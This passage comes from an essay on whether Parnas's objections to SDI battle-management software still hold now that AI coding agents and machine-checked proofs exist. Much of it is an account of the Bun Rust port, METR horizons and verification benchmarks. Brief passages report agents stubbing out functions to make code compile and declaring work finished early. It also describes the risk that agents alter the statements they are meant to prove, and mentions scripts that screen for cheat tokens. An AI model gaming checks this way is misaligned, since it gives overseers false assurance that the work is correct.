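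He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released. But outsiders can check that the new version exists and runs. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, which uses Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, some of which are part of Bun.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. He tried the method on three of the program's 1,448 files, then ran as many as 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy would write the code, and two others would look for faults in it without seeing the first copy's reasoning. At their fastest, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, a rate at which 10 million lines would take less than six days. None of the code worked yet, and once the copies had sorted out how its parts depended on each other, the compiler reported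 about 16,000 errors.

When Sumner told the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some of the troublesome functions with stubs, which compile but don't do the functions' work. He noticed and changed the instructions. The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks on one version of Linux. Sumner merged the new program only after all the tests passed on every platform.

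The port still introduced 19 known regressions, faults in things that had worked before. One came from a check that also added a file to one of Bun's records. The check always ran in Zig, but the agents translated it into a form that Rust leaves out of the released version of a program. The released version of Bun therefore stopped adding the file, although the version for developers worked.

Another regression came from a temporary number that the agents left in the code. It cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the limit. Battle management software with a similar limit on objects would pass a simulation with 200,000 objects but fail in an attack with 300,000.

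Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is about one for every 28,000 lines, which is impressive for such a fast rewrite. At the same rate, a 10-million-line program would contain about 355. These figures include only faults that the port introduced and people have since found. They exclude old faults that the agents copied, of which there was at least one.

SDI would have been a much harder job because its programmers would have had no earlier missile defense to copy and no tests based on a real attack. When it was unclear what the new Bun should do, the agents could look at the old one, which served as an extremely detailed specification. They also had tests that Bun's developers had built up over years of ordinary use, and people could try the new version on the same projects as before.

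Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* gives a more general explanation of such successes. If an agent can easily check its results, it can write a set of tests and keep improving the program against them, so most of its bad decisions do little lasting harm. Its author, an AI safety researcher, ran agents on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work. He judged that the agents completed three months to a year of useful work, although the code was of low quality and the agents tended to treat the work as finished too early. These are one researcher's estimates for tasks he did not name.

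He adds that building software through small improvements is substantially harder for agents when the software is a distributed system, in which many computers work together. Battle management software would have been one.

### Tasks that AI completes half the time

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that an agent can complete. It gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks and estimates, mostly from trials with skilled people, how long an expert needs for each one. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

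In May 2026, METR estimated that this horizon was "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure is the time a human expert would need. The agent usually finishes several times faster, although Anthropic writes that the model could work for 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

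*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the same model's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes for an 80% chance of success. This was already within the range the institute's typical experts expected for the end of 2026, so the horizon is rising quickly.

METR does not give a horizon for 99%, because that would need many more tasks, and very short ones, but its two published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the odds of success on a task that takes a person t hours are (16/t)ᵏ, which gives even odds at 16 hours. To give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, at the published figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes, k must be about 0.84. The formula then gives odds of 99 to 1, or a 99% chance, for a task of about four minutes. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the formula gives an even shorter time. This extrapolates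 far beyond the data, so it shows at most that a model could succeed at long tasks half the time and still make errors on fairly short ones.

Better checks can make up for an agent's lower success rate. Suppose engineers divide a program into 1,000 tasks, and an agent completes each one correctly 80% of the time. About 200 of the results will be wrong. If tests and reviews catch 95% of the errors, about 10 faulty parts will remain, not counting mistakes in the repairs. With a success rate of 50%, about 25 would remain, but checks that catch 99% of the errors would reduce that to about five.

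The checks therefore matter more than the choice between the two horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a computer can score the results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. SDI's hardest tasks would have been very messy, since nobody knew the right answers for unfamiliar decoys.

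Running the agent again fixes only some failures. METR found that an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. More attempts could help only with the rest.

### More code and less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that sells customer support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it.

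The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month.

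Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard the result as more of an upper limit than an average. The gains were largest in newer code and very small in old code. This is a bad sign for weapons software, which programmers may have to maintain for decades.

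Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But developers reversed or repaired merged changes no more often than before. The company could reasonably count this as a success, but the figures include only faults that someone has noticed. Customers who use a program every day notice many faults that would stay hidden in a missile defense that has never faced an attack.

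*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers human review of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for most of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the most automated group, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

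More code does not necessarily lead to much more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They then added up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

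| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the last figure leaves out any effect of agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software directly. App stores also received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had not yet discovered them.

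They attribute the pattern to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight at one stage, which is an assumption made here only to simplify the arithmetic, the output of that stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

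where X is the amount of code coming in and H is the human effort. Both start at 1, so Y does too. Doubling the code raises the output by 21%, but even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

For SDI, the worst bottleneck would have been realistic testing, which SDIO could not have eased by hiring more reviewers.

### Aircraft, cars and medical devices

Neither study measured how often AI-written code fails in an aircraft, a car or a medical device. He and colleagues studied a company that sells business software. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from signs such as ratings and downloads, and their data leave out software that organizations keep for internal use, which would include most weapons software. To support a claim about safety-critical code, a study would have to count the faults that remain in AI-written code after the usual checks and compare them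 with those in human-written code that passed the same checks.

There are good reasons to expect AI to help with such code. Agents can review every line twice, as they did for Bun, and write far more tests than a team of people would have time for. They also make it easier to move old programs into safer languages. Bun's Zig version sometimes crashed because one part of the program used memory that another part had already freed. The Rust compiler rejects most code with this error, and Sumner reports that the first Rust version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, though not all of them concern memory.

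The main argument against relying on agents is that their mistakes can be hard to spot. Sumner describes faulty code that compiled and looked plausible until a second copy of Claude found the error. If both copies share a misunderstanding, the second may miss the resulting error. Human reviewers could check the code more independently, but they have less time for each change when agents produce so many.

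A language model would be hard to qualify the way SCADE's makers qualified their code generator, because the model may produce different code from the same English request on different days. Engineers would therefore have to examine the model's code each time, including after each change.

### Parnas's predictions

Parnas thought automatic programming would always turn out to be programming in a higher-level language. Coding agents have proved him wrong, at least for many ordinary programs. Anthropic says its engineers can give Claude a goal without saying how to reach it, and can even give it an underspecified problem.

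He also argued that a specification without an algorithm would lead to a very inefficient program. This prediction has also been wrong for many tasks. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while ensuring that the code still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedups depend on how slow the original code was, but each model had to find the improvements itself.

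The size of SDI's software is also a weaker objection than it was in 1985. Agents could now produce 10 million lines in days or weeks, and engineers could throw away a bad version and start again.

Parnas's description of programming as "a trial and error craft" still fits. Coding agents have automated the trial and error, but they still depend on it. They made more than 6,000 recorded changes before Bun's port was ready. Automated trial and error works well when the trials resemble real use and someone can recognize an error.

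His objection about missing information matters most for SDI, and better coding agents do not resolve it. An agent today might take only hours to write a program to distinguish an enemy's warheads from its decoys, along with tests that the program passes, but both would depend on the same guesses about what the decoys look like.

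## Proof that a program meets its specification

Tests cover only the cases that a person or a coding agent comes up with, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. By 1985, according to Smith, the Defense Department had spent ten years and many millions of dollars on program verification. Verification was attractive for SDI because a proof can be checked without a war.

### A proof about interceptors

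The following invented routine goes through a list of targets and fires one interceptor at each until none are left:

```
assigned = 0
for each target on the list:
    if assigned < stock:
        fire one interceptor at the target
        assigned = assigned + 1
```

Here "stock" is the number of interceptors available at the start, and "assigned" is the number the routine has used. The specification is that "assigned" must never exceed "stock".

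The usual way to prove this is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass through it. In this case the invariant is that "assigned" is no greater than "stock". The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first pass, "assigned" is 0. The stock cannot be negative, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose the invariant is true at the start of a pass. If "assigned" is less than "stock", it is at most stock − 1, because both are whole numbers. Adding 1 makes it at most equal to the stock. If "assigned" already equals "stock", the routine does not fire and nothing changes. The invariant is still true in both cases.
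3. The invariant is therefore true after any number of passes, whether the list has three targets or 300,000.

A proof like this can catch errors that tests miss. Suppose a programmer decides to fire two interceptors at each target and adds 2 to the count each time, but forgets to change the check. The routine works in tests with 10 or 200 interceptors, because counting in twos reaches any even stock exactly. With a stock of 5, the count goes from 4 to 6 and exceeds the stock. A tester would find the error only by trying an odd number, but anyone who repeats the proof will get stuck at step 2, where adding 2 to stock − 1 gives stock + 1.

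Now suppose the programmer deletes the line that fires and the line that adds to the count. The routine then never fires. It still meets the specification, and the proof is even shorter, because "assigned" stays at 0, which is never more than the stock.

In computer science, a safety property is a rule that something bad must never happen, and a liveness property is a rule that something good must eventually happen. A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. The specification could rule out such a program by requiring the routine to assign as many interceptors as there are targets, or the whole stock if there are more targets than interceptors. The original routine also meets this requirement. The proof is much the same, but the new invariant is that after k targets, "assigned" equals the smaller of k and the stock.

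But this specification covers only the number of interceptors the routine assigns, so a routine that assigned them all to the first target could also meet it. Someone would have to add a requirement that each interceptor have a different target.

### What proofs could cover in 1985

Parnas agreed that people can prove things about programs, since programs and specifications are both mathematical objects. But the proofs he had seen covered programs "well under 500 lines" that did easily defined mathematical tasks. Verification researchers considered 500 lines a large program. Some people expected the SDI software to have 10 million lines, 20,000 times as many. He had never seen a proof of a program such as a model of the earth's gravity field, which is longer and has a less tidy specification. Programs that searched for proofs automatically were also far too limited for software of SDI's size.

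He had little faith in long proofs. Mathematicians have published many proofs with errors, and he thought proofs were reliable only when they were short, polished and carefully read. A proof about SDI's software would be long and complex, and probably only its author would read it.

Another problem was concurrency, in which several programs run at once and affect each other. Suppose two battle stations share a stock of 10 interceptors and have assigned nine. Station A reads the count, and station B reads it before A has updated it. Both find one interceptor left, order it to fire, and set the count to 10. The count has not exceeded the stock, but the stations have given 11 orders for 10 interceptors, and one target will get none. The proof does not apply because it assumes that nothing else reads or changes the count during a pass. Parnas wrote that the most practical proof techniques were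 limited to programs that run one step at a time. Researchers had made some progress with programs that send each other messages, but programs that share memory, as the stations' programs do, were harder.

The enemy would also be destroying the equipment. If an attack destroys a satellite carrying four of the 10 interceptors before the loss is reported, the routine continues to use 10 as the number in stock. The proof is still valid, but the number it relies on is wrong. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer despite a hardware failure, and it made "extremely unrealistic assumptions".

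SDI had no specification to prove its software against. Parnas thought this would make a formal proof meaningless even if the software were short. That is true of a proof that the defense would work, but not of proofs about some parts of the software. An engineer in 1985 could have required the software never to assign more interceptors than the defense had, without knowing anything about Soviet decoys. Proving this would have been useful, although it would have shown very little about whether the defense could stop an attack.

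### Whether anyone could believe a long proof

The most famous attack on program verification came several years before SDI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that verification was "bound to fail" because its supporters misunderstood how mathematicians come to believe a theorem.

A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues, then circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. If it survives, other mathematicians restate it in their own terms and use it in their work, and any of them may find a mistake, sometimes years later. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color conjecture in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it in 1890.

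De Millo and colleagues described proofs about programs as long but shallow, and thought nobody would ever read someone else's. They imagined a programmer who gives a computer a 300-line program, gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and has to take the message on faith. Some researchers wanted to reserve verification for a few critical uses, including missile systems. De Millo and colleagues replied that nobody could make themselves read such a proof, however high the stakes were.

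This argument was strong when people had to check proofs themselves, but it is much weaker now that a proof checker can go through all 20,000 lines. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, but these may be much shorter. They also have to trust the checker, but many people can use the same checker on many different proofs, so its faults have a good chance of being found. People can therefore come to trust a checker through a social process much like the one in mathematics, even if nobody reads the individual proofs. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that people develop proofs and programs socially, but see no conflict between this and formal verification.

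De Millo and colleagues had a second argument that does not depend on readers. Supporters of verification expected to prove small programs first and then combine the proofs into a proof of a large system. The critics answered that real systems are not collections of neat algorithms. The French national railroad's payroll program, for example, had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. Real programs also change all the time, and the critics saw no reason to think that a proof would still apply after a one-line change.

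This is partly right but exaggerated. The change to two shots per target invalidated the interceptor routine's proof, but only step 2 failed, and that failure identified the check that the programmer had forgotten to change. A proof checker can repeat an old proof on a new version of a program and report where it fails. Somebody then has to repair the program or the proof, and in a large system one change may break hundreds of steps.

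Their warning about overconfidence has held up better. They feared that designers who believed in a proof would remove safeguards, and they quoted the designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, who had made no special provision for run-time errors. In missile defense, the software should compare its count with reports from the launchers even if someone has proved the count correct, because the proof does not cover a destroyed satellite.

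The paper is still controversial. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that Harry Lewis of Harvard planned to include it in a book of classic computer science papers, but one of Lewis's colleagues wanted it left out for being a polemical overreach. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, published *Revisiting an early critique of formal verification* on his blog in March 2025.

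Tony Hoare, whose work in 1969 helped to found the field, became less sure that most software needed proofs. According to Communications of the ACM, he wrote in 1995 that the world "does not suffer significantly" from the problems his research had tried to solve. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof*, credited software's reliability to careful reviews, well-chosen tests and the removal of errors from products already in wide use. SDI could have had the reviews and some of the tests, but its software would never have been in wide use, so proofs would have been more valuable for SDI than for most software.

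### The program, the model and the world

Even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the program's model fits the world, a problem Smith thought more serious than the size of the software. The model is a simplified picture of the part of the world that the program will deal with, and designers choose it before they write the program. The specification and the program both use the model's terms, so the proof shows only that they agree with each other. In 1985 there was no theory of how to judge whether a model fits the world.

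One of his examples is a traffic light that uses metal detectors under the road to sense whether anyone is waiting. The designers modeled traffic as vehicles that contain a lot of metal, so a cyclist may wait a long time for a green light because a bicycle contains too little iron to trigger the detector. A proof that the light always turns green after the detector responds would not help the cyclist.

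A more alarming example occurred in the American missile warning system, when an operator mounted a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a spare computer. By chance, the main computer then had a problem and the spare took over. People briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack. The software may have processed the data exactly as specified, but the specification was based on the assumption that the data came from real sensors.

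The same gap limits simulated battles. A simulation is built from a model, so it can reveal that a program handles the modeled situations badly, but not that the model is wrong. The designers who overlooked the rising moon in 1960 would probably have left it out of a simulation too.

Smith thought verification had some use, because anyone who tries to prove something about a program has to state its assumptions precisely and may notice errors while doing so.

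His argument applies to all engineering, since bridge builders also work from simplified models of wind and steel. If it ruled out missile defense, it would rule out bridges too. But engineers have learned from many bridges, including some that fell, where their models are inaccurate and how much extra strength to allow. He makes a similar point when he says that people accept most programs because they have worked well for a long time in real use. SDI was unusual because its model was uncertain and there was no experience to draw on.

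### The case for proof and simulation

John McCarthy was well placed to defend verification because he had invented some of its main methods. He made his case in several papers in the summer of 1985. They are drafts, including a letter with the recipient's name left blank, and it is unclear whether he ever published them.

McCarthy's most general claim, in *Computing for SDI*, is that "no law of computer science" prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. Anthony Ralston, a computer scientist, had told the journal *Science* that there was no prospect in the foreseeable future of writing 10 million correct lines of code. In *Statement on SDI*, a draft dated 7 August, McCarthy (1985) replied that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million correct lines, or 100 million.

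He was right that there is no such law, but Ralston had made a forecast, which can be correct without such a law. The reply also doesn't address Parnas's main point, that nobody could have good grounds for trusting the software before a war.

McCarthy (1985) addressed that problem in his letter of 31 July. He pointed out that many programs already had to deal with emergencies too dangerous or expensive to create for a test, and that programmers had ways to make them reliable. He named two methods, computer-checked proofs about parts of a program and simulated battles "even more complex and more stressing than a real attack".

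A simulated battle can contain more missiles than a real one, or destroy more of the defense's satellites, which would be a good test of whether the software can keep up and recover from damage. It is harder to say that a simulation's decoys are more demanding than those in a real battle, because a million balloons of a familiar kind may be easier to deal with than ten of a kind that nobody has thought of. The number of simulated battles that engineers would need is another difficulty.

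In *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy wrote that verification could be used only if the simulated environment were available as a program. An engineer can prove something about the interceptor count from the code alone, but proving that the defense will destroy nine-tenths of the warheads also requires an exact description of the missiles, decoys, sensors and weapons, so that the proof can follow what happens after each shot. The resulting theorem would be about how the defense performs against a simulated enemy.

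McCarthy knew that the description would be uncertain, and wanted software that could adapt. He thought the uncertainty made proofs especially important. One good reason to agree is that a simulated battle uses one rate of cooling for each balloon, but a proof can cover a range of rates, as the proof about the learned model did. If engineers could set wide enough limits, they would not have to predict exactly what the enemy would do. However, the enemy could choose a balloon outside the limits, and if the limits were very wide, the defense might be unable to do what the engineers wanted to prove it could.

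He also noted that the enemy's decoys and other countermeasures would rely on computer programs, which would be hard to debug too. This is fair for elaborate decoys, and the attacker could not rehearse against the real defense either, but a decoy can also be a plain balloon, which needs no software.

Two years later, McCarthy (1987) made the more modest argument, in a letter to the *Stanford Daily*, that if the programs were well tested, any remaining bugs were unlikely to show up in a single attack. This argument depends on the attack being like the tests, since a bug that is very rare in tests may be common in conditions the tests left out.

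### The telephone network

McCarthy's main evidence that large programs can work the first time was AT&T's electronic switching software, which routed telephone calls across the United States. McCarthy wrote that the program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections between its nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and had worked well "from the moment it was put into operation". AT&T had never tested it end to end before then.

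His figures for the length of the AT&T program do not agree. *Computing for SDI*, in a file dated three days before the letter, gives it about the same length as the 10 million instructions expected for SDI. The August statement gives close to 50 million lines. Even at the smaller figure, it would be a very large program that worked, so the comparison deserves an answer.

One difference is that engineers understood telephone networks better than missile defense. Smith was impressed by how well telephone companies could model their lines and connections, and even predict statistically how people would use them. Callers may all ring at once on a holiday, but unlike an attacker facing a missile defense, they are not looking for a way to defeat the system.

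AT&T's long-distance network failed anyway on 15 January 1990. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) is the company's official account, which Kemp posted to an online forum. At about 2:30 in the afternoon, a computer in New York that routed long-distance calls had a minor hardware fault. It stopped taking new calls for a few seconds while it recovered, and automatically notified the routing computers connected to it. When it began sending calls again, the other computers started to update their records to show that it was back.

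A flaw in the software left the processor that held these records vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during those seconds, they damaged some of the processor's data, and it shut down to restart. A duplicate processor took over, then failed the same way when another closely spaced pair of calls arrived. The failures spread from one routing computer to the next.

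According to *All Circuits are Busy Now*, the problem affected all 114 of these computers and blocked more than 50 million calls in nine hours, although call volume was lower than on a normal Monday. The cause was a single misplaced "break" statement in a program written in C. AT&T had introduced the error in December, in an update intended to let the network reach a backup signaling system more quickly. The company had tested the update rigorously in its laboratories.

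The fault came from a later update, so the crash does not disprove McCarthy's claim that the software worked when AT&T first turned it on. The crash also somewhat supports his argument about leftover bugs. The faulty software handled everyday traffic for about a month before the crash, so the network would probably have been working if an attack had come on a randomly chosen day in that month.

The flaw was in software that runs only to recover from a fault. But during an attack, the enemy would be damaging equipment everywhere, so SDI's recovery software would run constantly, and a bug that was rare in peacetime could appear within minutes.

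AT&T's engineers also had time to recover. They took nine hours, about 18 times as long as a missile's flight, to stabilize the network by suspending some of its signaling traffic, and they went back to the previous version of the software the next day. A missile defense could not have reduced its load this way, because the enemy would control the number of missiles.

The crash supports McCarthy's case for proofs more than his case for testing. AT&T's designers understood how the network should behave, and they could have specified that the records must stay intact however close together the calls arrive. An attempt to prove this would probably have exposed the flaw, which rigorous tests had missed.

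### Verified software since 1985

Researchers have since proved much larger programs correct. The best known are seL4 and CompCert. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that manages the computer's memory and controls which programs may use it. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program specifies. Researchers who tested compilers found thousands of bugs in ordinary ones but no case in which the proved part of CompCert produced wrong code.

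CompCert and its proof take up about 150,000 lines. The seL4 kernel has roughly 9,000 lines of code, and its developers spent around 20 person-years on the proof. Proofs have therefore passed Parnas's limit of 500 lines, but his doubts about size still apply. SDI's 10 million lines would be about 1,100 times as long as seL4, so at the same rate a proof would take about 22,000 person-years. Better methods should reduce that figure, and AI systems have begun to write such proofs. Even so, *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) reports that people still disagree considerably about how practical it is to build systems with computer-checked proofs.

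Concurrency, in which many activities run at once, is a much weaker objection to proving software correct than it was. According to *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, a 2017 post to a cryptography mailing list, the proof of seL4 depended on having no concurrency. CertiKOS, a later system, is concurrent, yet its proof took far fewer years of work than seL4's.

The verified systems most like battle management software are distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three of them, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, ran tests with deliberately awkward network and disk behavior, and compared the systems with one another. In more than eight months they found 16 bugs:

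| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and other software | 11 |
| Tools used to carry out the verification | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate | 0 |

Finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because such protocols are very hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs even in mature systems without proofs. The study covers only three research prototypes and may have missed bugs, but it suggests that proofs work well on the parts they cover.

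Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about whatever lay outside the verified code. Verdi's connecting code relied on each client request arriving in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's connecting code relied on the network delivering every message exactly once. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data, and if it lost an update, some users would never see the change.

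SDI's software would have been especially exposed to bugs like these, because it had to connect so many sensors and weapons over links that the enemy would have been attacking. One of the two specification bugs could also occur in a missile defense. IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a request more than once if the network duplicated it. If the request were an order to fire, the defense could waste an interceptor and still meet its specification.

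The bugs in the tools raise a new version of Parnas's worry about faulty proofs, because in two cases IronFleet's tools could report that an incorrect program was verified. People no longer have to find every mistake in a long proof by hand, but they do have to test the tools that check it. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the tools and the connecting code, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The connecting code and specifications are typically only a few hundred lines long, so engineers can test them much more thoroughly than a whole system.

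Researchers have also made some progress on damaged hardware. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the system can continue when one crashes, and their proofs account for such crashes. The proofs assume that a computer either follows its program or stops, so they do not cover a damaged sensor that keeps sending false readings, or a count of interceptors that includes some the enemy has destroyed.

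These systems also need more than half of their computers to agree before they act. A system with five computers can keep working after losing two. If an attack destroys three, the remaining two stop accepting commands, because the other three may have agreed on commands that the two never received. Stopping still meets Verdi's specification, which contains only safety properties. IronFleet also set out to prove a liveness property, that the system will eventually respond, but this property sets no deadline, and a missile defense that responded after half an hour would be too late.

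## Programs proved correct by AI

Few engineers prove their programs correct, because the proofs take so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that each line of the seL4 kernel needed 23 lines of proof and half a day of one person's time. He expects language models to do most of this work. A model would write both the program and the proof, and a proof checker would reject any invalid proof and send the model back to try again, so nobody would need to trust the model.

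The idea combines two of the jobs that people proposed for AI in the 1980s, writing the code and checking it. It also offers a way around the shortage of human reviewers. Kleppmann thinks people could eventually stop reading AI-written code, just as they no longer read the machine code that compilers produce.

### From a specification to a checked program

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this method "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal request and proves nothing. Their procedure works as follows:

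1. The model receives a formal specification. It consists of preconditions, which the program may assume about its input, and postconditions, which must be true of its output.
2. The model writes the code and the proof. In the languages Dafny and Verus, the proof is mostly hints such as loop invariants, and a program called a solver fills in the steps. In Lean, the model has to supply more of the steps itself.
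3. A script looks for known ways of cheating. For example, the word "sorry" in Lean marks a gap in a proof, and "assume(false)" in Dafny lets anything follow. The model is also not free to change the specification.
4. The checker accepts the result or reports errors.
5. The model uses the errors to revise the code, the proof or both, until the checker accepts them or the model runs out of attempts.

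A proof can catch errors that tests miss. In the earlier example of a program that assigns weapons to targets, a coding agent kept its old method after the defense acquired a second type of weapon, and all the old tests still passed. If the specification requires the highest expected number of kills, the agent must also prove that no other assignment does better. The old method does not always find the best assignment, so no valid proof exists, and the agent has to find another method or give up.

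### What people still have to trust

Once a checker has accepted the proof, people no longer have to trust the model, but they still have to trust several other things:

- The specification must describe what people want, because the checker compares the program with nothing else.
- The checker must reject every invalid proof.
- The compiler must translate the program correctly, and so must any supporting code that the program uses when it runs.
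- The hardware must carry out the instructions.
- The assumptions about the environment must be true, such as that a sensor reports real measurements.

The checker is probably the smallest of these concerns, at least in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small section of Lean's code called the kernel checks proofs. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. Dafny and Verus also depend on their solvers, which are much larger than Lean's kernel.

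A proof checker is useful only if the AI agent cannot interfere with it. A coding agent can usually change files and run commands, so it might alter the statement it was meant to prove. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that keeps the agent in an isolated workspace, checks which axioms a proof depends on, and ties each acceptance to one exact version of the result.

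The code that a verified program relies on can be a bigger problem. The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The tests revealed a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. The error was in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on but the zlib proof did not cover.

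### Results on small programs

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, older verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software. One typical task was to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. They tested nine models from 2025, which usually had five attempts at each task. The main results leave out a large set of Lean tasks whose specifications were weaker:

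| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models did best in Dafny, where the solver does much of the proving. They wrote code easily but struggled with the proofs, and their longer solutions were more likely to fail. Most tasks required a single function, and solutions were typically under 100 lines.

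*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) scored code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 programming problems in Lean. It compared each specification a model wrote with one that people had checked. The model's postcondition is *sound* if it accepts only outputs that the checked one accepts, and *complete* if it accepts all of them.

If a routine has five interceptors and three targets, it should assign three interceptors. A postcondition that requires only "assign at most five" accepts three but also accepts zero, so it is complete but not sound. One that requires the correct number and also an interceptor kept in reserve is sound but not complete, because it rejects the correct answer of assigning all five when there are five or more targets.

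OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems, a sound and complete specification for 52.3%, and a valid proof for 4.9%, with one try at each task. When models had to produce all three, the best succeeded 3.2% of the time.

The specifications matter more for trust than the proofs, which attracted the most attention because they were the bottleneck. If a model's attempt at a proof fails, the checker rejects it and only time is lost, but the checker cannot detect that a specification written by a model is too weak.

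Proof-writing then improved quickly. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence (2026), an AI company, announced that its agent Aleph had scored 100% on VERINA and that the benchmark's creators had confirmed the result. It also claimed 94% on VeriSoftBench, a test based on real software. The company was advertising its own product, but academic studies also report high success rates. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, used an agent with Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 318 theorems in a collection called reglang, where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best agent in another study solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight real Rust projects.

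Kan and colleagues' agent and the one tested on the Rust projects had to prove statements that already existed. Models do far worse when they have to write everything themselves. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites results from VeriContest, a benchmark for complete verified programs in Rust. On its LeetCode problems, which are exercises like those used in job interviews, GPT-5.5 succeeded end to end 5.51% of the time. Vempaty and colleagues' own system of seven agents reached 7.79%, but it worked under different rules, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

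### Proofs of millions of lines

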